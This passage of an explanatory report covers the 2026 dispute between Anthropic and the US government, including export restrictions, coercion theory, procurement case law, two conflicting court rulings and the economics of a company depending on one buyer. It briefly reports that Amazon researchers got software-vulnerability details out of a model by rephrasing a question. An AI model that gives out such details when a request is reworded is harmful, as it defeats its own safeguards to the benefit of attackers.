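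Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, Reuters reported. Roytburg cites media reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had gotten information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models could reveal them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this a normal ability of any model that writes secure code.

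The legal basis was uncertain. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, which usually means handing over something like source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The department could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on many of those answers. But the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, while the order applied to all foreign nationals.

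It is unclear whether the order was connected to the contract dispute. Hegseth welcomed it, writing that each passing day showed why the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic "forever". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that relations between the government and Anthropic were already so bad that it was hard to tell a safety measure from "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes". It also called the order arbitrary because no formal testing process lay behind it. But a different department issued the order, and that department had a specific security report to act on. It also lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, which then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government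 had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

There is no public evidence that officials offered to withdraw the order if Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms. Without such an offer, the order was not a threat in Nozick's sense, at least with respect to the contract. It was a regulation, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The philosopher Scott Anderson's account of coercion fits the order better. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) puts less weight on the pressure of a particular threat and more on one side's power to limit what the other can do.

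On that account, the Pentagon and Anthropic were never equals, however scarce Claude was, because the government could stop Anthropic from selling to its other customers, while Anthropic could only decline to sell to the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework for reviewing new models, which the administration finalised in August but did not publish, is "voluntary" in name only. If so, each time developers release a major model, they need the goodwill of a government that is also their customer. They may then accept a procurement condition that they would refuse from any other customer, even if no official mentions a penalty.

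## What the courts have allowed

US courts give the government nearly complete freedom to decide what it buys and from whom. They intervene mainly when officials use a purchase to punish speech, control what a seller does outside the contract, or scare other companies away from doing business with someone. Two federal courts applied these rules to Anthropic in 2026 and reached opposite results. In August, a judge in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws.

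### The buyer's freedom

*Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) is the leading case on the government's freedom as a buyer. A 1936 law required companies that sold to the federal government to pay at least the minimum wage prevailing in their locality. Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, set a single minimum for steelworkers across a group of eastern states, and several steel companies sued, arguing that "locality" meant a much smaller area. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to sue because nobody is entitled to sell to the government. Like a private business, the Court said, the government may "determine those with whom it will deal" and set its own terms.

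*Perkins* was mostly about who could sue, so it does not make every purchase condition lawful. Congress later allowed companies to challenge wage rules of this kind, and bidders who lose a federal contract can now contest an unfair award. But a company still cannot demand a contract by arguing that its own terms are more sensible than the government's.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Perkins* in answering the government's argument about Hegseth's post banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. The government had argued that nobody should take the post literally, since Hegseth had no power to issue such a ban. Judge Rita Lin replied that the Pentagon could enforce it anyway "by quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. A buyer's freedom to choose its suppliers can therefore make an order effective even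 if no law supports it.

### Contractors who criticise the government

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions is the main limit on the government's freedom as a buyer. Under this doctrine, the government may not require anyone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to contractors. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its board in public and in the press. The board ended his contract. The Court held that the county could end the contract for almost any reason, but not to punish him for speaking on matters of public concern.

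A contractor claiming retaliation has to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason it lost the contract. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Courts weigh those interests under the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 case about a teacher dismissed for writing to a newspaper. The test favours the government more than the ordinary free speech rules do, because a public body has to get its work done.

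The court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* on the same day as *Umbehr*. Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies that its police called in turn. The city removed O'Hare from the list after its owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The court held that O'Hare could sue because political loyalty was irrelevant to the towing work.

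Both companies already had a working relationship with the government. In *Umbehr*, the court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. A new AI developer that criticises the Pentagon and then fails to win any work may therefore have a weaker case than Anthropic, which already had an agreement.

### Conditions inside and outside a funded programme

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court reasoned that the government had chosen to pay for one service and not another, and that a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate programme that it funded itself.

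In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the court rejected a requirement that organisations taking federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared that this would make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were among the people they most needed to reach. The court objected that an organisation can't hold a belief for one programme and drop it when spending its own money. The government may define the programme it pays for, but may not use the payment to control speech outside it. Chief Justice Roberts admitted that this line "is hardly clear", because officials can define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition.

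An "any lawful use" clause is the kind of condition *Rust* allows, because it concerns what the Pentagon may do with a product it is paying for. *Rust* would not cover a clause that required Anthropic to endorse autonomous weapons publicly or to drop its limits for private customers.

A condition that leads a developer to retrain its shared model is harder to classify. The change affects private customers even if the clause mentions only government use. But if the developer could have made a separate government version and decided it was too expensive, the government can argue that it never asked for anything outside the contract. A developer would have a better argument if the clause covered something the developer cannot separate by customer, such as the data used for initial training.

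### Buying and regulating

Courts also ask whether a government that claims to be acting as a buyer is really regulating. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the state refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Supreme Court struck the policy down because Congress had already decided how to punish those violations and Wisconsin was adding its own penalty. The refusal had nothing to do with how well a company would do its work for the state.

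Seven years later, in the *Boston Harbor* case, the court allowed a condition that also concerned labour relations. A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbour and required every contractor on the project to accept a union agreement that included a promise not to strike. The court reasoned that a private developer might want the same thing, and that the condition applied to one particular job.

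Both cases were about whether states had intruded on federal law, so they don't directly limit the federal government. But the D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning against a president in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had issued an order barring agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The government defended the order as a way to get reliable supplies, but the court found that it regulated labour relations across a large part of the economy and conflicted with a right Congress had left to employers.

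These precedents are easier to apply to the contractor ban than to "any lawful use". A condition on using Claude in military systems resembles the one in *Boston Harbor*, because it concerns the work the government is buying. Telling a contractor not to use Claude for its own payroll resembles Wisconsin's policy. But to win on this ground, Anthropic would still need to find a federal law that the ban contradicts.

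### When money becomes coercion

The Supreme Court has come closest to quantifying coercion in cases about federal grants to states. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, and the court considered this mild encouragement.

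*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) involved much more money. States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, could lose all their existing Medicaid funds. Medicaid accounted for over 20 percent of the average state's budget, and the federal government paid between 50 and 83 percent of its cost. The threatened loss was therefore about

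20% × 0.50 = 10% to 20% × 0.83 = 17%

of a state's budget. Chief Justice Roberts called this "economic dragooning", and seven of the nine justices agreed that the threat was unconstitutional. He declined to say exactly where encouragement ends.

The table compares these shares with what Anthropic stood to lose in February 2026, when its yearly revenue was about $14 billion. The table again uses $2 billion for the wider losses.

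| Threatened loss | Share of budget or revenue | Supreme Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Part of South Dakota's highway funds | Less than 0.5% | Allowed |
| A state's existing Medicaid funds | More than 10% | Coercive |
| The Pentagon agreement, at $100 million a year | 0.7% | None |
| Wider losses of $2 billion | 14% | None |

By this measure, losing the Pentagon agreement was mild pressure and the wider penalty was severe. But a company could not win a case with the table alone. The Medicaid ruling protects states because the Constitution gives them their own powers that Congress must not take over. No equivalent rule protects a company from losing a large share of its revenue, even if it is a small firm that gets all its income from the Pentagon. The size of a loss matters more in a free speech case, where a court asks whether the penalty would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

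### Pressure through other companies

The government can also hurt a critic by pressuring the companies the critic depends on. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a third party to punish or suppress the group's speech.

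Vullo had denied that speech was involved, since she was dealing with insurance. The Pentagon similarly described its dispute with Anthropic as one about contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Vullo* to reject that defence, because officials can suppress speech by targeting a speaker's business relationships.

Hegseth announced his contractor ban publicly, whereas the NRA alleged that Lloyd's heard from its regulator in a private meeting. But *Vullo* applies only if the official meant to punish or suppress speech. If Hegseth was only trying to get a term into a contract, the ban might be illegal for other reasons, but not under *Vullo*. Much of the litigation in 2026 was therefore about why the government acted.

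### The California ruling

Judge Lin's ruling of August 27 covered three measures: the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post, and the formal designation under section 3252, a 2010 law on supply chain risks in national security systems. She found that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, although they grew out of a contract negotiation. In *Janus* (2018), the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state as speech on matters of great public concern, and the limits on military AI are at least as important to the public as government pay.

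Lin then looked for evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo justifying the designation included a criticism of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had long accepted the same two limits and first raised a supply chain risk after the disagreement became public.

The government reasonably argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Lin thought the record showed one official working towards a deal while others made an example of the company, which fits the emails. But Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused the contract term. This is good evidence that the term mattered too, even though press coverage of the dispute had begun weeks earlier.

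Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government could not win just by showing that it had other reasons too. It had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, and Lin found that it had not proved this. She also refused to apply the *Pickering* test, which is easier on the government, because barring a company from all federal work and ordering contractors to boycott it went far beyond ending a contract. These were acts of "sovereign power, not contractual power". She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too, since the measures reached agencies and businesses with no connection to national security.

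At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Umbehr*, 30 years earlier, that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government contracts in retaliation for their speech.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, meaning a fair procedure before a serious loss. A due process claim based on a damaged reputation also requires the loss of a legal right or status. The Supreme Court found both in a 1971 case about a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had a right to compete for a government contract, though not to receive one, and the government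 had taken that right away while calling the company an adversary.

Officials gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Lin thought this mattered because the officials' main fear, that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, rested on a technical misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

Finally, Lin held that the designation violated section 3252. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required its letters to congressional committees to discuss milder measures, but the six it sent were identical and discussed none. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at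 the time, wrote it instead.

Lin ruled for the government on some claims. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. AFPI, which supports the government, conceded that she was right to reject national security as "a phrase that ends judicial review", but thought she had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty about its supplier.

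### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies can challenge exclusions under that law only in the D.C. Circuit.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

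On September 25, a majority of Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. They cited Claude's built-in restrictions, its past refusals and the dispute over its use in a military operation. In their view, the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic had a bad motive, because a supplier could create the risk by sincerely trying to prevent harm.

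The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This makes the case resemble *Rust*, in which the government decided what it would pay for. But the distinction leaves out a third possibility, which Lin had found persuasive, that officials excluded Anthropic because they were angry about its public criticism of the Pentagon.

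The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then letting it contest the exclusion. The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but an agency may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration by early June, three months after the exclusion.

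Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. President George H. W. Bush appointed her, so the judges did not divide by party.

### How both rulings can stand

The two laws define the risk differently and send cases to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
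| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the law itself | Required first, unless urgent |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Cause of the government's action | Public criticism | A refused contract term |
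| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

A judge could accept both readings of the statutes, because Anthropic might not be an adversary but its product could still fail the Pentagon. The rulings also cover measures of different breadth. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld lets the Pentagon refuse to buy Claude and keep it out of subcontractors' work for the department. It does not revive the president's ban on use by all agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, both of which Lin set aside. The government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban.

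The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, and Michael's memo supplied most of the reasoning for each. He could in theory have had a different motive under each law, but more likely one of the courts misread his reasons.

The courts also disagree about notice. Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days before her ruling. The court held that the government should have let a company respond before labelling it a Chinese military company, unless the government could show a specific need for speed. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court found it acceptable for Anthropic to respond after the government had acted. The urgency exception in the 2018 law may explain the difference. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it is hard to see why it could not have waited a week for Anthropic's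 response.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also cites the conflict with the California ruling. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, according to Morse.

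In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words in 2018 point to a different kind of threat. Although "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, in the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier law. Congress may well have wanted to cover more suppliers, but that doesn't prove it wanted to cover honest ones.

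The majority's reading has few obvious limits. Many software products refuse instructions their makers consider unsafe, and any such refusal could interrupt a customer's work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a response from a technology trade group, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That would be a strange result for a decision that found no speech at stake, but a contractor who cannot tell which reason officials will give has good cause to stay silent.

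The government's appeal of Lin's first order, issued in March, is before the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about the First Amendment, the Supreme Court will have a strong reason to take the case.

### What remains lawful and what is unsettled

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin's orders never required it to use Claude or stopped it from moving to a competitor. The Pentagon may also ask every bidder to allow "any lawful use" and reject those that refuse. Anthropic does not dispute this. The Pentagon could therefore have achieved most of what it said it wanted in February by letting the agreement lapse and telling its contractors not to use Claude in military work.

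That last step might have needed legal support, because the Pentagon has no direct contract with a subcontractor. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Lin noted that the rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has formally barred, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

Courts have not settled whether refusing a contract term can be protected speech. Anthropic refused to take part in something it believed was wrong and gave its reasons publicly, which goes beyond declining a price or a delivery date. If such a refusal counts as expression, the government could rarely punish a company for it beyond withholding the contract. Otherwise, officials can always cite the refused term as their reason, and a company would need unusually frank evidence to prove retaliation, like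 Hegseth's post, which future officials may be more careful not to put on social media.

### The neutrality rule

None of these cases decided whether the federal neutrality rule is constitutional. *Rust* gives the government a good defence, because an agency may insist that the tools its staff use give accurate answers. The rule's vague wording may not make it unconstitutional. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told officials to consider "decency and respect" when awarding arts grants. The Court said vagueness matters less when the government is paying for something than when it is imposing penalties. But it warned that it would see the case differently if officials used the grants to penalise disfavoured views.

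That warning applies to the executive order more than to GSA's final clause. The order names one set of ideas, DEI, as an example of what agencies should not buy, whereas the clause calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. A developer would have a stronger case if an agency repeatedly ended contracts over liberal answers and ignored conservative ones.

The rule would also be harder to defend if it reached the products that developers sell to everyone else. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are the developer's speech, but if they are, the government could not simply order private chatbots to be neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. GSA's June draft was more open to this objection because its ban on ideological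 judgments in choosing training data would probably have affected commercial models too. The final clause still requires reasonable efforts in how the seller trains the model, but a seller can probably meet it with a system prompt used only in the version for federal employees.

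## What dependence on one buyer does to a company

A customer that provides most of a company's revenue can insist on a low price from the start. It can also wait until the company has spent money on serving it and then demand better terms. Research on US companies suggests that this dependence is most dangerous for young companies, and that the government has, on average, been a safer major customer than another business. A buyer can also come to depend on a supplier. The Pentagon, for example, needed seven months to remove Claude from its systems.

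### Monopsony and hold-up

The economist Joan Robinson introduced the word monopsony to economics in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), for a market with a single buyer. To attract another seller, the buyer has to offer a higher price, and it usually has to pay its existing sellers that price too. Suppose one developer would build a government model for 10 and another would do it only for 14. If both get the same price, two models cost the government 28, which is 18 more than one model would. If the second model is worth only 16 to the government, the government won't buy it, even though the developer would have accepted 14. A monopsonist therefore buys less, and pays a lower price, than competing buyers would.

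The government is too small a customer to do this in the general market for language models. It comes much closer in the market for models adapted to classified US military work, which hardly anyone else needs. Even there, a developer with many commercial customers can decline and put its engineers on other projects.

Hold-up can happen even if the seller had many possible customers at first. Oliver Williamson explained in *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979) that many companies may compete for a contract, but once the winner has made specialised investments, it and the buyer are largely stuck with each other. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Klein, Crawford and Alchian defined the amount at risk as the difference between what an asset earns from its current user and what the next-best user would pay.

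Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a government model that is worth $80 million to the government and $10 million to anyone else. The government wants exclusive use, so the developer can sell the model elsewhere only if the deal fails. The project creates a gain of $30 million (80 − 50), and the two sides agree on a price of $65 million, which gives each $15 million.

After the developer has spent the money, the government asks for a lower price. Refusing won't bring back the 50, so the developer has to compare the government's new offer with the 10 it could get elsewhere. A deal is now worth 80 − 10 = 70 more than no deal. If the two sides split that equally, then

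new price = 10 + 70/2 = 45.

The developer loses 5 on a project that should have earned it 15. To break even, it would have to win 40 of the 70, or 57 percent. If it foresees this loss, it won't build the model, and the government won't get a product it wanted. The government therefore has its own reason to make a promise it can't easily break.

The table shows how different arrangements change the result, in millions of dollars. Every renegotiation splits the gain equally.

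| Arrangement | Developer receives | Developer's profit | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable long contract | 65 | 15 | 15 |
| Renegotiation after the spending | 45 | −5 | 35 |
| Renegotiation when a rival's model would give the government a gain of 40 | 25 | −25 | 55 |
| Government pays 20 in advance, then renegotiates | 65 | 15 | 15 |
| Renegotiation when a second buyer would pay 60 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

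A long contract protects the developer only if the government has to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Procurement in Times of Fiscal Uncertainty* explains that courts let the government end a contract for its own convenience even if the contract doesn't mention this right. The contractor can usually recover the cost of work already done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. In the example, that would leave the developer with nothing instead of 15. A take-or-pay clause offers stronger protection because it makes the customer pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery.

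Sharing the cost protects the developer without relying on a later promise, because the developer already has the government's 20 when the renegotiation begins. A second buyer also helps, even if it never buys anything and values the model less than the government does. An offer of 20 from that buyer would raise the renegotiated price to 50 and let the developer break even.

Ownership also affects how much each side invests. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover every event. The owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves out, and so has more reason to invest in it. If the government owned the model's weights and the developer could not sell them to anyone else, the renegotiated price would fall from 45 to 40. But if the developer owned everything, an agency might hesitate to spend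 months preparing data for a model it could not keep.

A customer can also demand something other than a lower price. Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2013), in *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle*, mention that Procter & Gamble planned to pay its suppliers after 75 days instead of 45. Government buyers can be strict about specifications. TCU Magazine's *The Risks of Government Contracts* describes a supplier whose metal parts had harmless scrape marks. A government inspector wanted the parts free of scratches, so the supplier threw them away, bought a new machine and hired more staff.

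For an AI developer, the new demand might be to change what the model refuses. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" after Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, so the timing resembled a hold-up. But Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. A hold-up would be much worse for a developer that had built its whole business around one agency.

### Evidence from companies with a few large customers

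US-listed companies have to disclose their largest customers, so researchers can compare companies that depend on a few buyers with companies that don't. The usual measure of concentration sums the squares of the major customers' shares of sales. A company with one customer scores 1, while a company that gets 50 percent of its sales from one customer and 20 percent from another scores 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29.

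*Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) found that companies whose sales were more concentrated among a few customers earned higher returns, although economists had long expected large customers to squeeze their suppliers' profits. The sample contained 45,442 relationships between suppliers and customers from 1977 to 2006, according to strategy+business' *Suppliers Benefit from Having Just a Few Big Customers*. These suppliers made less on each sale before overheads, which suggests that big customers pushed prices down. But the suppliers saved more than they lost, because serving a few customers let them spend less on selling and administration and hold less stock.

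Patatoukas studied only companies with an operating profit, so the sample would have excluded any supplier that a powerful customer had pushed into losses. Irvine and colleagues included loss-making companies. More than a fifth of their 49,760 yearly records, which ran from 1977 to 2007, showed an operating loss. On average, a supplier got 33 percent of its sales from major customers but accounted for only 2 percent of those customers' costs, so the supplier usually had far more to lose.

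Irvine and colleagues largely confirmed the earlier result for profitable companies, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between customer concentration and return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) was 0.03, compared with −0.11 in the full sample. The damage was greatest among young companies, defined as those on the stock market for seven years or less.

| Average for young companies | Least concentrated fifth | Most concentrated fifth |
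|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −0.7% | −8.9% |
| Return on shareholders' equity | −0.5% | −14.4% |
| Selling and administrative costs, as a share of sales | 38% | 69% |

Irvine and colleagues attribute the difference to spending on particular customers, which a company can't easily reverse when sales fall. If a large customer cuts its orders, the supplier still has to pay for the staff and equipment it acquired to serve that customer. Selling and administrative costs responded less to changes in sales at companies with a concentrated customer base. Young companies of this kind also faced a higher risk of financial distress. At older companies, the researchers found that customer concentration had no significant effect on profitability after adjusting for size, growth and other differences.

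Concentration doesn't explain the whole gap between the two columns. A young biotechnology company, for instance, may have large losses and a single partner because it has no finished product. The researchers also looked at changes within companies, which is better evidence of cause and effect. When a young company's customers became more concentrated, its return on assets tended to fall. But a struggling company might also lose its small customers first and be left with the large ones.

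The published version, *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle* (2016), focuses on the age of the relationship rather than the age of the company. It finds that concentration goes with lower profits early in a relationship and higher profits later. This fits the theory, since the supplier has to make its specialised investments before it can benefit from them. But the later years include only relationships that lasted, and customers and suppliers tend to end bad ones.

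Newly listed companies may face a similar trade-off. The American Marketing Association's *How Should Revenues Be Distributed Across Customers* (2018) reports that, among about 1,000 such companies, having revenue concentrated in a few customers helped a company when it listed its shares but cost it roughly $7 million the following year.

Dependence can also make it more expensive to raise money. Dhaliwal, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *Customer concentration risk and the cost of equity capital*, found that shareholders require a higher return from companies that rely on a few major customers. The link was stronger for suppliers that were more likely to lose a major customer or would suffer more from the loss. This matters for AI developers because they spend heavily years before they make a profit. If investors want 12 percent a year instead of 10, a $1 billion training project that pays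 off after three years has to bring in $1.40 billion instead of $1.33 billion.

That result is compatible with Patatoukas' finding, because a supplier can earn good profits from a large customer while its shareholders reasonably worry about what would happen if the customer left.

### Whether government is a safer customer

Irvine and colleagues excluded government customers in their working paper, so the losses they found among young companies may not apply to government contractors. The government is unlikely to go bankrupt and doesn't usually stop buying when the economy shrinks.

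Goldman (2020), in *Government as Customer of Last Resort*, used the financial crisis of 2008–09 to test how much this stability is worth. By 2009, federal contractors had a 15 percent higher market value than similar companies, spent 18 percent more on buildings and equipment, and received 26 percent more bank credit. The benefits also reached nearby businesses in industries that supplied contractors, where an average amount of government purchasing reduced local job losses by 48 percent.

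Cohen and Li (2020), in *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability*, found that a supplier's profitability rose with the concentration of its major government customers but fell with that of its major corporate customers. They attribute the difference to government demand being more predictable, which lets a supplier get more out of the investments it makes for the government. For example, a specialised machine bought to serve a government customer is more likely to stay in use than one bought to serve a corporate customer.

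These studies give a government contractor some reason for confidence, but they describe averages. In *Big G*, Cox, Müller and colleagues (2020) examined all federal procurement contracts and found that they tend to be short and that spending in a given sector is only moderately persistent. Total government demand can therefore be stable even though individual suppliers often lose their contracts. A developer that relies on one contract is exposed to decisions about that contract even when the federal budget is steady.

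The financial crisis also differed from the shock that hit Anthropic. In 2008, the government kept buying while private customers were short of money. In 2026, it stopped buying from Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the economy, while the company's private sales grew very quickly. For an AI developer whose models can offend an administration, political risk may well outweigh the protection that government sales provide in a recession. The research can't settle this, because neither Goldman nor Cohen and Li studied companies whose products express opinions or refuse instructions.

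Most of the apparent disagreement in this research comes from comparing different companies and customers. The profitable companies Patatoukas studied had coped with their large customers, whereas Irvine and colleagues included many companies that had not. Cohen and Li separated government customers from the rest. Most AI developers are young and have made large losses, so they resemble the companies that customer concentration hurt most. A government customer might reduce that danger, but only if it makes a long commitment, which the Pentagon did not do in its 2025 agreements.

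### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

The Pentagon had 180 days, until about September 1, 2026, to remove Claude. In mid-March, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in US operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon could announce a ban quickly, but before it could stop using Claude, it had to find other models and fit them into its classified systems.

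Roytburg reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work and was promising that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". On September 10, after the original deadline, Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved. He told reporters, including Vincent, that work on Maven, the Palantir system that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier.

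The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about five weeks late. The Korean news site inews24 (2026), summarising the same report, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had led the dispute with Anthropic and had an interest in saying this, but his claim is plausible because the replacements were newer models. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed this mostly on GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or use AI in their email.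 A poorly connected system can therefore hurt an agency far more than using the second-best model.

Anthropic could have benefited from hold-up during these months. The Pentagon had trained staff and built software around Claude, and much of that investment would have been worth less with another model. A supplier that wanted to exploit this could have raised its price or refused to help with the transition. Anthropic offered to help, but officials could not have been sure in advance that it would.

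Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading developer can change from month to month. This is the Pentagon's best argument for having several suppliers. The change also gave smaller companies an opening. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals and investors were calling small defence AI startups.

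Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to demand better terms from any developer that has already paid to build a government version of its product, so such a developer should worry when the Pentagon signs up its competitors. But if the Pentagon builds systems that can switch easily between models, developers may have to spend less on fitting their products into them, which would leave them with less to lose.

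### How dependence could affect training

Nobody seems to have studied whether an AI developer's dependence on a customer changes how it trains its models, so the likely effects have to be inferred from hold-up theory and research on other industries.

A developer that depends on the government for most of its revenue would find it harder to refuse a change the government wants. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a year from the government. One has total revenue of $14 billion, so it would lose less than 1 percent of its revenue if it refused and lost the contract. The other has revenue of $150 million and costs of $140 million. If it lost the contract and could quickly cut only $20 million of its costs, its $10 million profit would become a $70 million loss. Its leaders might object to the request just as strongly, but refusing would put the company at risk.

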